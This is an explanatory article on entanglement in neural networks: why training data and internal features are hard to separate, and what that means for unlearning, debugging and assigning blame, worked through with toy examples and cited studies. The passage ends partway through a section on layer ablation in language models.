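# Entanglement in deep learning: why parts and training data are hard to separate, and what follows for debugging, unlearning and accountability

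## What does it mean to call a deep learning system entangled?

Deep learning builds software by fitting a large mathematical function to examples instead of writing instructions by hand. The function is a neural network, and what it can do depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts the weights jointly to reduce one overall measure of error, so nobody assigns a job to any individual weight. Entanglement is the sharing of structure (inputs, components, features, weights) that makes it hard to change or remove one thing without affecting others, or to blame one thing alone. It matters to engineers who must repair a model that gives wrong answers, and to companies that must remove somebody's data from a model already trained on it.

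### A tax program and a neural network

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses ordinary tax software to show what learned systems lack. One module calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong, a programmer checks whether the deductions module gave the right answer for the income figure it received. If it did, the fault lies in the income module. Repairing that module may expose a bug elsewhere that the old error had hidden, but it cannot create one. All of this depends on a specification, which states the correct output for each input.

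A neural network has no line of code where someone could find the error. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that an ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas generative AI systems are, in a colleague's words, "grown more than they are built". Inside them are matrices containing billions of numbers.

Deep learning systems differ from ordinary programs in degree, since parts of ordinary programs also interact in ways nobody planned. Kästner and colleagues give the example of call forwarding and call waiting, two telephone features that each work alone but conflict when a call arrives on a busy line. An engineer can resolve that conflict by writing a rule for which feature goes first, whereas developers turn to machine learning precisely when nobody could write the rule.

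### How a network gets its weights

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, combines the results and applies a non-linear function. The values that the neurons compute for a given input are the network's activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The weights start at random values. The algorithm draws an example, or a small batch of them, and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

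new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

In gradient descent, a single example can change many weights at once, and each weight ends up as its random starting value plus the sum of small steps from many examples.

Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples to give the network broad knowledge, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower set, such as radiological images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

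Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer affects it. The forget set is the training data whose effect should be removed, and the retain set is the training data whose effect should be kept. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that requests for unlearning vary a good deal. A person may invoke a legal right to have personal records deleted, while a safety team may want a model to lose knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

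### Four senses of the word

Researchers use "entanglement" for at least four different things.

*Signal entanglement* occurs among the inputs to a machine learning system. The model weights them relative to one another, so changing one input alters the role of the rest. *Component entanglement* occurs in a pipeline, where several models pass their results to one another. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for an image-captioning system in which the mistakes of three models combine into one bad caption.

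*Feature entanglement* occurs within a single network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature as, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across neurons. Often a neuron does not correspond to a single feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares this entanglement to spaghetti code and imagines an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind them. Its evidence comes from small networks that each draw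 a single picture, so the comparison remains a hypothesis for large models.

Some authors infer feature entanglement from behaviour alone, which is riskier. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good, so that their ratings of moral and grammatical quality correlate. When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the correlation was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown it. The weights were the same throughout, so a correlation in the answers is only indirect evidence about what the network shares internally.

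*Data entanglement* means that each training example's effect is spread across the weights and mixed with the effects of the others, which makes that effect hard to remove. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measure a related overlap with an entanglement score, which compares the network's internal representations of the forget set and the retain set.

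A system can be entangled in one of these senses but not in another. A linear regression has no hidden neurons, and so no feature entanglement, but its inputs and its training examples are entangled. A network might represent each feature with its own neuron and still have learned each feature from thousands of overlapping examples. An engineer who found the neuron behind an error in that network would still not know which training data led to it.

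### Changing Anything Changes Everything

The best-known account of signal entanglement comes from Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google. Their 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argues that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because of entanglement. If a model has input signals x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of values in x₁ changes, the weights or importance of the other n − 1 signals may all change too. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

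Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, convergence thresholds and the selection of data, as well as to inputs. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) adds the number of layers. Together, these choices define one optimisation problem, which training solves by adjusting the weights jointly, so no choice affects only one weight. Data selection determines which errors contribute to the loss, and the sampling method determines how often they do. The convergence threshold determines when training stops and the weights become fixed. Even a change that looks minor can matter. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, illustrate the principle with an engineer who changes the default value of an input from 0 to −1.

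"Everything" overstates the original claim, which is that the other weights *may* change. How much they change in a given system has to be measured. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured one case in a driving system, where one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and another uses that output to detect cars. They cut the depth model's test error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detector on the new output, but the detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. This small loss probably occurred because the new depth model was better at close range but worse far away, where most cars in the data were. An entangled system's behavior can therefore still be explainable, but improving one part is not guaranteed to improve the whole.

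An obvious remedy is to train several models separately and combine their answers in an ensemble. Sculley and colleagues accept that this helps where a problem divides naturally into parts. In many cases, though, ensembles work because their members make different mistakes, which then partly cancel, and the benefit of each member depends on the errors of the others. Suppose two models have errors that average zero, with standard deviations a and b and correlation r. The average of their two predictions then has an error variance of

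(a² + b² + 2rab) / 4.

With a = b = 1 and no correlation, this comes to 0.5. If an engineer improves one model so that a falls to 0.9, but the new version makes mistakes much like its partner's, with r = 0.9, the variance of the ensemble rises to about 0.86. Improving one model has made the system worse, even though the two models share no weights and the other one did not change. Wu and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the improved model makes exactly the same predictions as its partner and the combination loses all the extra information the old version supplied.

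*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still classifies entanglement as a form of technical debt in models and their code.

### Three data points

The smallest useful example needs no network at all. Take the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept, and fit it by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. There are three training examples:

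- A has inputs (1, 0) and target 1.
- B has inputs (0, 1) and target 1.
- C has inputs (1, 1) and target 3.

No pair of weights fits all three. A and B call for weights of 1 each, which would give C a prediction of 2 instead of 3. The loss is

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 3)².

Setting both slopes to zero gives 2w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, so both weights equal 4/3. The table shows what happens to these weights when something changes and the model is refitted.

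| What the fit uses | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| A and B (C deleted) | 1 | 1 |
| B and C (A deleted) | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C, without the input x₂ | 2 | none |
| A, B and C, with x₁ = −1 instead of 0 in B | 1 | 2 |

Deleting A changes w₂ from 4/3 to 1. A has a zero for x₂, so its own error does not depend on w₂, and gradient descent on A alone would never move w₂. Deleting A still affects w₂ because C's error depends on the sum of the two weights. Without A, w₁ can rise to 2, and w₂ = 1 then fits both B and C. No single example determines either weight, and no one can identify the part of 4/3 that came from A.

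The last two rows show signal entanglement in the same model. Dropping x₂ changes the weight on x₁. Changing the default in one cell from 0 to −1, the kind of edit Shankar and Garcia mention, changes both weights.

### Why the small case has an exact answer

Although the weights mix the examples, deleting one here is easy and exact. The equations for the weights depend on the examples only through five sums, those of x₁², x₂², x₁x₂, x₁y and x₂y. The examples mix only when the equations are solved, so someone who has kept the five sums can subtract A's contribution from each and solve again without looking at B or C. The loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, and with these examples it has a single lowest point. The final weights therefore depend on the data, not on where training began or the order in which it took the examples.

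A large network's loss is not convex, so training can settle at many different low points. Zhao and colleagues say this is why the effect of particular data on the weights is so hard to trace. Training also depends on chance, through the starting weights and the order of the batches. Triantafillou and colleagues note that two runs with different random seeds yield slightly different weights even on the same data. Comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect of the example with the effect of the seed. The network also has no short list of sums to keep, because what an example contributes to each step depends, in a complicated way, on all the other weights at that moment.

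Recording the steps that an example caused and subtracting them later can fail to remove its influence, as the three data points show. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and training visits each example once, adding the error times the inputs to the weights after each prediction. This is gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of one half. In the order A, B, C, the weights go to (1, 0), then (1, 1), then (2, 2), so C contributes (1, 1). In the order C, A, B, they go to (3, 3), then (1, 3), then (1, 1), so C contributes (3, 3). Subtracting (3, 3) from the final weights gives (−2, −2), whereas a run without C ends at (1, 1). The subtraction fails because the steps for A and B had already corrected for C. In the convex case, more passes with shrinking steps would bring every order to the same answer, (4/3, 4/3). A network has no such common end point, and every later update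 depends on the earlier ones, which is one of the reasons Bourtoule and colleagues give for the difficulty of unlearning.

Retraining without the forget set still works, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues knew of no exact method for neural networks that avoids it, though some designs confine the retraining to part of the system. The obstacle is how much computation retraining can take. For the three data points, it means solving two equations again, but for a leading language model it means repeating a pretraining run of weeks or months, possibly to remove one person's records.

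## Why does training mix many features into the same neurons and weights?

Each weight in the model fitted to three data points corresponds to a known input, but the hidden neurons of a deep network have no such labels. Training could give every useful property of the input its own neuron, yet in language models it seldom does. Researchers offer two main explanations. The first is that mixing is an efficient way to fit many features into a limited number of neurons. The second is that much of the mixing is an accident of the training method, which settles on a solution that mixes features even where one that separates them exists.

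### Features as patterns across neurons

A distributed representation encodes each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This lets the same neurons represent more things. Ten on/off neurons can represent ten different things if each neuron stands for one, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if each thing has its own pattern. But when several things are present at once, their patterns combine, and the result may look like the pattern for something else.

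Elhage and colleagues treat features as directions partly because of a well-known result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Directions are also easy for a network to use, because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out with a single weighted sum.

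A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are not polysemantic and respond to one recognisable feature, such as a curve at a particular angle. One reason to expect this is that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, so something must be working against this alignment.

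Elhage and colleagues suggest the cause is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these extra directions, its features interfere, so a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

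### Five features in two dimensions

To see when the trade is worthwhile, Elhage and colleagues built a small network with made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates the real world, where most pieces of text have nothing to do with any given person or subject. The network must squeeze the list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

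x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. Multiplying that sum by Wᵀ gives its dot product with every feature's direction. The bias b is then added, and the ReLU, a non-linear function, changes negative numbers to zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

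With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depends on sparsity:

- When the features are dense, meaning always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and ignores the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it stores the four most important as two opposed pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

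A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

If the ReLU is missing, none of this happens. A purely linear network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse they are. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. Because the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is squared, a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one, and squeezing in an extra feature never pays. With a ReLU and a single active feature of value 1, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now cost nothing, which explains the opposed pairs. A negative bias makes small positive overlaps free as well.

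### Reading the pentagon

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72° apart, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading along each direction is then the cosine of its angle from feature 1's direction.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Raw reading | After the ReLU | With a bias of −0.31, then the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
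| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the two large negative readings. The bias removes the two small positive ones, but also lowers the reading of the active feature. Lengthening all the directions by about 20% and setting the bias to −0.45 brings that reading back to 1. Weaker inputs still read too low. A true value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads as 0.

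Training therefore has to find a compromise. Suppose each input has one active feature, and all five features are equally likely and equally important. With no bias and directions of length 1, the squared error averages 0.064. The full correction halves it to 0.032, and a milder one, with directions 10% longer and a bias of −0.2, reduces it to 0.018. A network of the same width that stores two features perfectly and returns zero for the other three averages 0.2, so the pentagon has a much lower error even though its outputs are never quite right.

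This advantage depends on features rarely being active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, their directions partly cancel, and each reads as 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads as 0.62. No bias can correct this, because the absent feature has the highest reading. When each of the five features is absent from 80% of inputs, two or more are active together on 26% of inputs. When each is absent from 90%, this falls to 8%.

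The same arithmetic explains why strengthening one feature changes the readings of others. Steering strengthens a feature by adding its direction to the activations of a running model. If feature 3 is active and an engineer adds one unit of feature 1, the activations become the same as in the previous example. The reading for feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.19, and feature 2 appears although nobody added it. The clean-up worked because the unwanted readings belonged to absent features and were small or negative, but an intervention can violate either condition. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which steering one concept accidentally shifted others.

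The pentagon's two hidden neurons correspond to its horizontal and vertical axes, and each has weights for several features. If feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis, the first neuron's weights for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the second's are 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. Removing the first neuron would damage all five features and removing the second would damage four, so neither can be removed to delete just one feature.

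Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to the toy model, and said it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, even when its layer has enough space to keep those features separate. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this can happen when features are at right angles to each other but their directions do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, have directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons. The neurons then compute (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere, so adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers f₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by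 the overlap of feature directions and by whether some decoder, a rule for reading the features back, can still recover each feature accurately enough.

How well features can be recovered from shared neurons depends on the decoder. Suppose one neuron stores two sparse features as an opposed pair, so that its activation is f₁ − f₂. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder can recover almost all the variation in both, whereas the best linear decoder recovers only half. With many features, a single linear map that must read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. With a suitable encoding, methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width that grows little faster than that number itself. A network may therefore still contain a feature that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied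 to the activations, fails to find.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. The toy model only has to reproduce its inputs, while a useful layer must compute something new from the inputs it receives. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes/no tasks on sparse inputs, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Some computation in superposition is still possible, since Elhage and colleagues got a small network to compute absolute values this way.

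How much a network can compute with shared neurons remains open, and one promising example has not held up. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced this performance to the training targets. A quirk of the architecture had mixed a little of every input into each target, and the network relied on that mixture. Without it, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. A network trained on the mixed targets also lost its advantage as soon as training continued on clean ones. This is only one design, but the result weakens the case for assuming that a real network computes as compactly as it stores information.

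### Two networks, one skull

The rival account starts from a comparison in which a shortage of space was not the problem. Kumar and colleagues took a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each Picbreeder image is produced by its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns its colour. An evolutionary algorithm altered these networks at random and combined them, adding neurons and connections over the generations. No one had set out to breed a skull.

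Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image over 100,000 steps. The two networks' output images look identical. Because each input is a position in the image, every hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, and these pictures differ sharply between the networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular, high-frequency patches, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

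The contrast was clearest when Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and broke its symmetry in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. Changing a single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, changing the weights that affected the apple's size also changed the stem.

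A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept, such as the pattern on both sides of a face, with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems, even when the outputs are perfect.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they checked whether its features were merely rotated away from its neurons, like the two features at 45°. Re-plotting the activations along the directions of greatest variation made the patterns slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. The contrast between the two networks also remained when they swept weights along random directions, which does not favour the neuron axes. Networks that used only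 ReLUs, instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture of functions, were disorderly too.

The comparison, however, changes many things at once. The evolved network grew from a small one, people selected its ancestors, and symmetry appeared in those ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues think this order matters most, because later changes could build on the symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished image. They do not blame gradient descent itself, and cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm was given finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way, and produced more bloated networks than the originals. They also say that more varied data, other architectures or an added penalty might help. Because they judged the pictures by eye, their first study has no measure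 of how much more orderly one network is than another.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) attempted such a measure on the same images in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They slightly change each non-zero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. A weight that hardly affects the picture also passes, so the score reflects robustness as well as good organisation.

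Their results suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions with the right wiring. When they kept the evolved network's wiring pattern, randomised the other weights and trained again, some symmetrical neurons appeared. They also tried pruning, which means deleting parts of a network and retraining what remains. Their method removes one of any two neurons in the same layer that have nearly identical activations. It cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer patterns. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same size, so having fewer connections is not enough. The score also depended on the number of layers, peaking at a different depth for each image and dropping quickly on either side.

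Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture but changed the training objective in *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original study. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations through a narrow bottleneck, and added its reconstruction error to the first network's loss. Irregular activations are hard to compress, so this penalty favours regular ones. Gradient descent with the penalty produced butterfly networks whose neurons were visibly more symmetrical, though the results were "not always consistent" and varied with the random seed. The two networks shown as successes also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

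Sheppard and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97. Networks on this task often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer typically took 98,000 steps to solve at least 99% of the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the compression penalty cut this to 8,000. Better internal organisation could explain the speed-up, but the result does not prove it. In some settings, even a compressing network with fixed random weights more than halved the number of steps, so any constraint that keeps the activations simple may provide part of the benefit.

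Evidence from large language models is less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether its arithmetic had become unified or separate mechanisms now covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal workings. One found that a transformer trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules, and others found that language models do arithmetic with a mixture of heuristics. These findings support the "fractured" half of the hypothesis better than the "entangled" half, since a model can have many separate rules that do not disturb one another.

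A stricter test would need a tidy version of the same model for comparison, like the one Picbreeder provided for the skull. Do and colleagues kept to simple layered networks because nobody has established what the tidy solution would look like for transformers.

### Efficient packing or an accident of training?

Both processes can occur, and they have different causes. In the toy model, mixing lowers the loss. In the skull experiment, the trained network had the same layers as the evolved one, which uses only 24 distinct activation patterns in total. The trained network therefore had room for an orderly solution, so lack of space can't explain why it didn't find one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry. The pentagon shows that this doesn't explain every case, since it arises simply because five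 features can't each have their own dimension when there are only two.

Even when a network has fewer dimensions than features, the training objective affects how many features it stores. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models with 20 dimensions and 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Ordinary training stored all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels tested. Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause errors, dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level. The set-up makes this outcome likely, because the alterations scale with the size of the whole input and can swamp a weak feature. The result still shows that changing the objective can greatly change how much features overlap in the same space.

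Some sharing is worth keeping because it reflects how features are related. Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference and distinguish it from incidental interference, where the features are unrelated. Interference between marine biology and abstract algebra is incidental: a model can use the same dimensions for both with little harm because they rarely come up together. The days of the week may share dimensions because they form a cycle, arranged with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Methods such as sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into separate features, can discard that arrangement, losing some of what the model learned about the days.

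The difference between superposition and fracture matters for repairs. A feature in superposition still has one direction, and the difficulty is changing it without disturbing the features that overlap with it. When a concept is fractured, there is no single place to change, so correcting the mechanism that adds up animals would leave the one that adds up office supplies unchanged.

### Why data alone cannot settle it

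No amount of data can guarantee that a network will separate the factors that vary independently in the world. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for unsupervised learning, in which a model sees data without labels and tries to recover the independent factors that produced them.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose an image depends on hair colour, z₁, and foliage, z₂, which vary independently and follow the standard normal distribution. Now define

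u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine z₁ and z₂. A model built on u₁ and u₂ can therefore generate the same images with the same frequencies as one built on z₁ and z₂, but changing u₁ alone changes both the hair and the foliage. No quantity of unlabelled images can show which pair is right. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a joint probability density. Infinitely many transformations make every new variable depend on every old one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof converts each factor to a normal distribution, rotates, and converts back.

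The theorem does not directly cover the skull networks, which learned from a target colour for every pixel, but they illustrate a similar ambiguity. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) hypothesizes that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ after an intervention. The weight sweeps were such an intervention on the skull networks.

The theorem allows separation, but only with assumptions about the model or the data. For instance, a learner can usually recover factors that combine linearly and are not normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using the leading methods of the time, and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they could not reliably tell which models had separated the factors well. A developer who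 wants to control hair and foliage separately therefore has to supply something besides the images, such as labels, a restricted architecture or a penalty that is larger for some solutions than for others.

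## Can a wrong output be blamed on one component?

When a neural network gives a wrong answer, superposition makes it hard to find and repair the faulty component, because removing one neuron disturbs every feature it helps represent. Blame can also be unclear when the components are separate models, even if anyone can read what passes between them.

### Three models and one bad caption

Nushi and colleagues studied an image captioner that passes each picture through three models. A visual detector lists words that match the picture, with a confidence score for each. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and selects one.

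For a picture with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector listed a blender, though with a score of only 0.57. As Kästner and colleagues point out, the language model then built an implausible sentence around the word, and that sentence ranked only 108th of the 500. The reranker picked it despite the blender's low score. A better result from any of the three models would probably have kept the blender out of the caption, so all three contributed to the error.

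Correcting one model can also make the final caption worse. The system described another picture as "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When the language model received a corrected list of words, which gave more weight to "glasses", the new caption described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear. There was no person in the picture, but the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, and captions that added a person scored better.

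Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers to simulate each repair to find out which would help most. Workers corrected one model's output by hand, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers rated the new caption. The table shows the results for 1,000 images.

| Output corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
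| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but the reranker produced the larger gain. That doesn't show that the reranker made the most mistakes, because it comes last, and a person who picks the best of its top ten captions also throws out many that the other two models had made worse. Correcting only the detector's list of activities did not help (57.1% of captions were satisfactory), partly because the language model turned correct activities into phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

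The gains from making the three repairs separately sum to 27.5 percentage points, and making them together adds 29.1. The gains nearly add up when averaged over many images, so a manager could use them to decide where to spend money, but they don't show which component was to blame for the blender error.

This method works only if the parts have clear boundaries and people can understand what passes between them. A crowd worker can delete "blender" from a list of words, but nobody can correct thousands of activations by hand when many features overlap in them. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), who present *iNNspector*, a system for debugging neural networks, observe that an error in a deep learning model often has no definite connection to a source.

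### Ablation and activation patching

Inside a network, researchers usually look for causes by changing a component and watching the output. In an ablation they switch the component off or replace its activations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this with factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. The procedure has four steps:

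1. Run the model on the prompt and record the score it gives to the leading answer, "baseball".
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace one component's activations as soon as the model has computed them.
3. Let all the later layers compute their own activations from the altered values.
4. Compare the new score for "baseball" with the old one.

The replacement value may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. In activation patching, researchers choose the other prompt so that it differs from the original in one respect. For example, they may run a model on a true statement and on a false version of it, then copy one neuron's activation from the second run into the first. If the model now labels the true statement false, that neuron carries information about the difference.

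When a neuron's activation is replaced to test its role, the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 for a true statement and 1 for a false one, and the model is reading the true one. Setting the activation to 2 removes the information about which statement the model is reading. Setting it to 1 inserts the wrong information, and setting it to 0 moves it further in the wrong direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on one scale, with 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the activation from the opposite statement. On that scale, switching the neuron off by setting it to 0 is a dose of −2. An engineer who saw the model fail afterwards might blame the loss of the neuron when the cause was the extreme value.

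### When either part is enough

Even a perfect ablation can fail to find a cause. Suppose a network's output is

output = max(a, b), with a = b = 1,

and that an output of 1 is the error. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, because b is still 1. Setting b to 0 changes nothing either. Only removing both brings the output to 0. An engineer who tests one component at a time would therefore clear both, although together they produce the whole error.

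If the output is min(a, b) instead, removing either component brings it to 0. Each single ablation therefore assigns the whole error to one component, so the blame adds up to twice the error. The blender caption was roughly like this, since the error required all three models to fail.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids both totals. It starts with every component absent, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in output. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. With max(a, b), the first component added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 1/2. With min(a, b), the second component added gets all the credit, so the averages are again 1/2.

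| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Output without a | 1 | 0 |
| Output without b | 1 | 0 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0 |
| Blame from single ablations | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley shares always add up to the error, but here they are the same for two networks that need different repairs. Fixing one component corrects the min(a, b) network, but the max(a, b) network stays wrong until both are fixed.

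The split also depends on the engineer, who has to decide what value counts as "absent", accept that every order deserves equal weight, and list the components. If a is listed as two neurons, either of which would produce the error alone, the three interchangeable components each get a third of the blame, and b's share falls from ½ to ⅓ although the network is the same. An exact calculation also needs the output for every combination of components. A language model with 32 layers, each with two main blocks, has 2⁶⁴ combinations of blocks, or about 18 billion billion, so in practice researchers can only estimate the shares from a sample.

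### Language models that lose a layer

Real language models have something like the max(a, b) problem. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total. At the end, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next word.

Because the blocks add their outputs, McGrath and colleagues could measure a block's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what it adds to the final score when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the block and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since losing a block should also disrupt whatever depends on it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the direct effect was larger for most prompts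 and layers.

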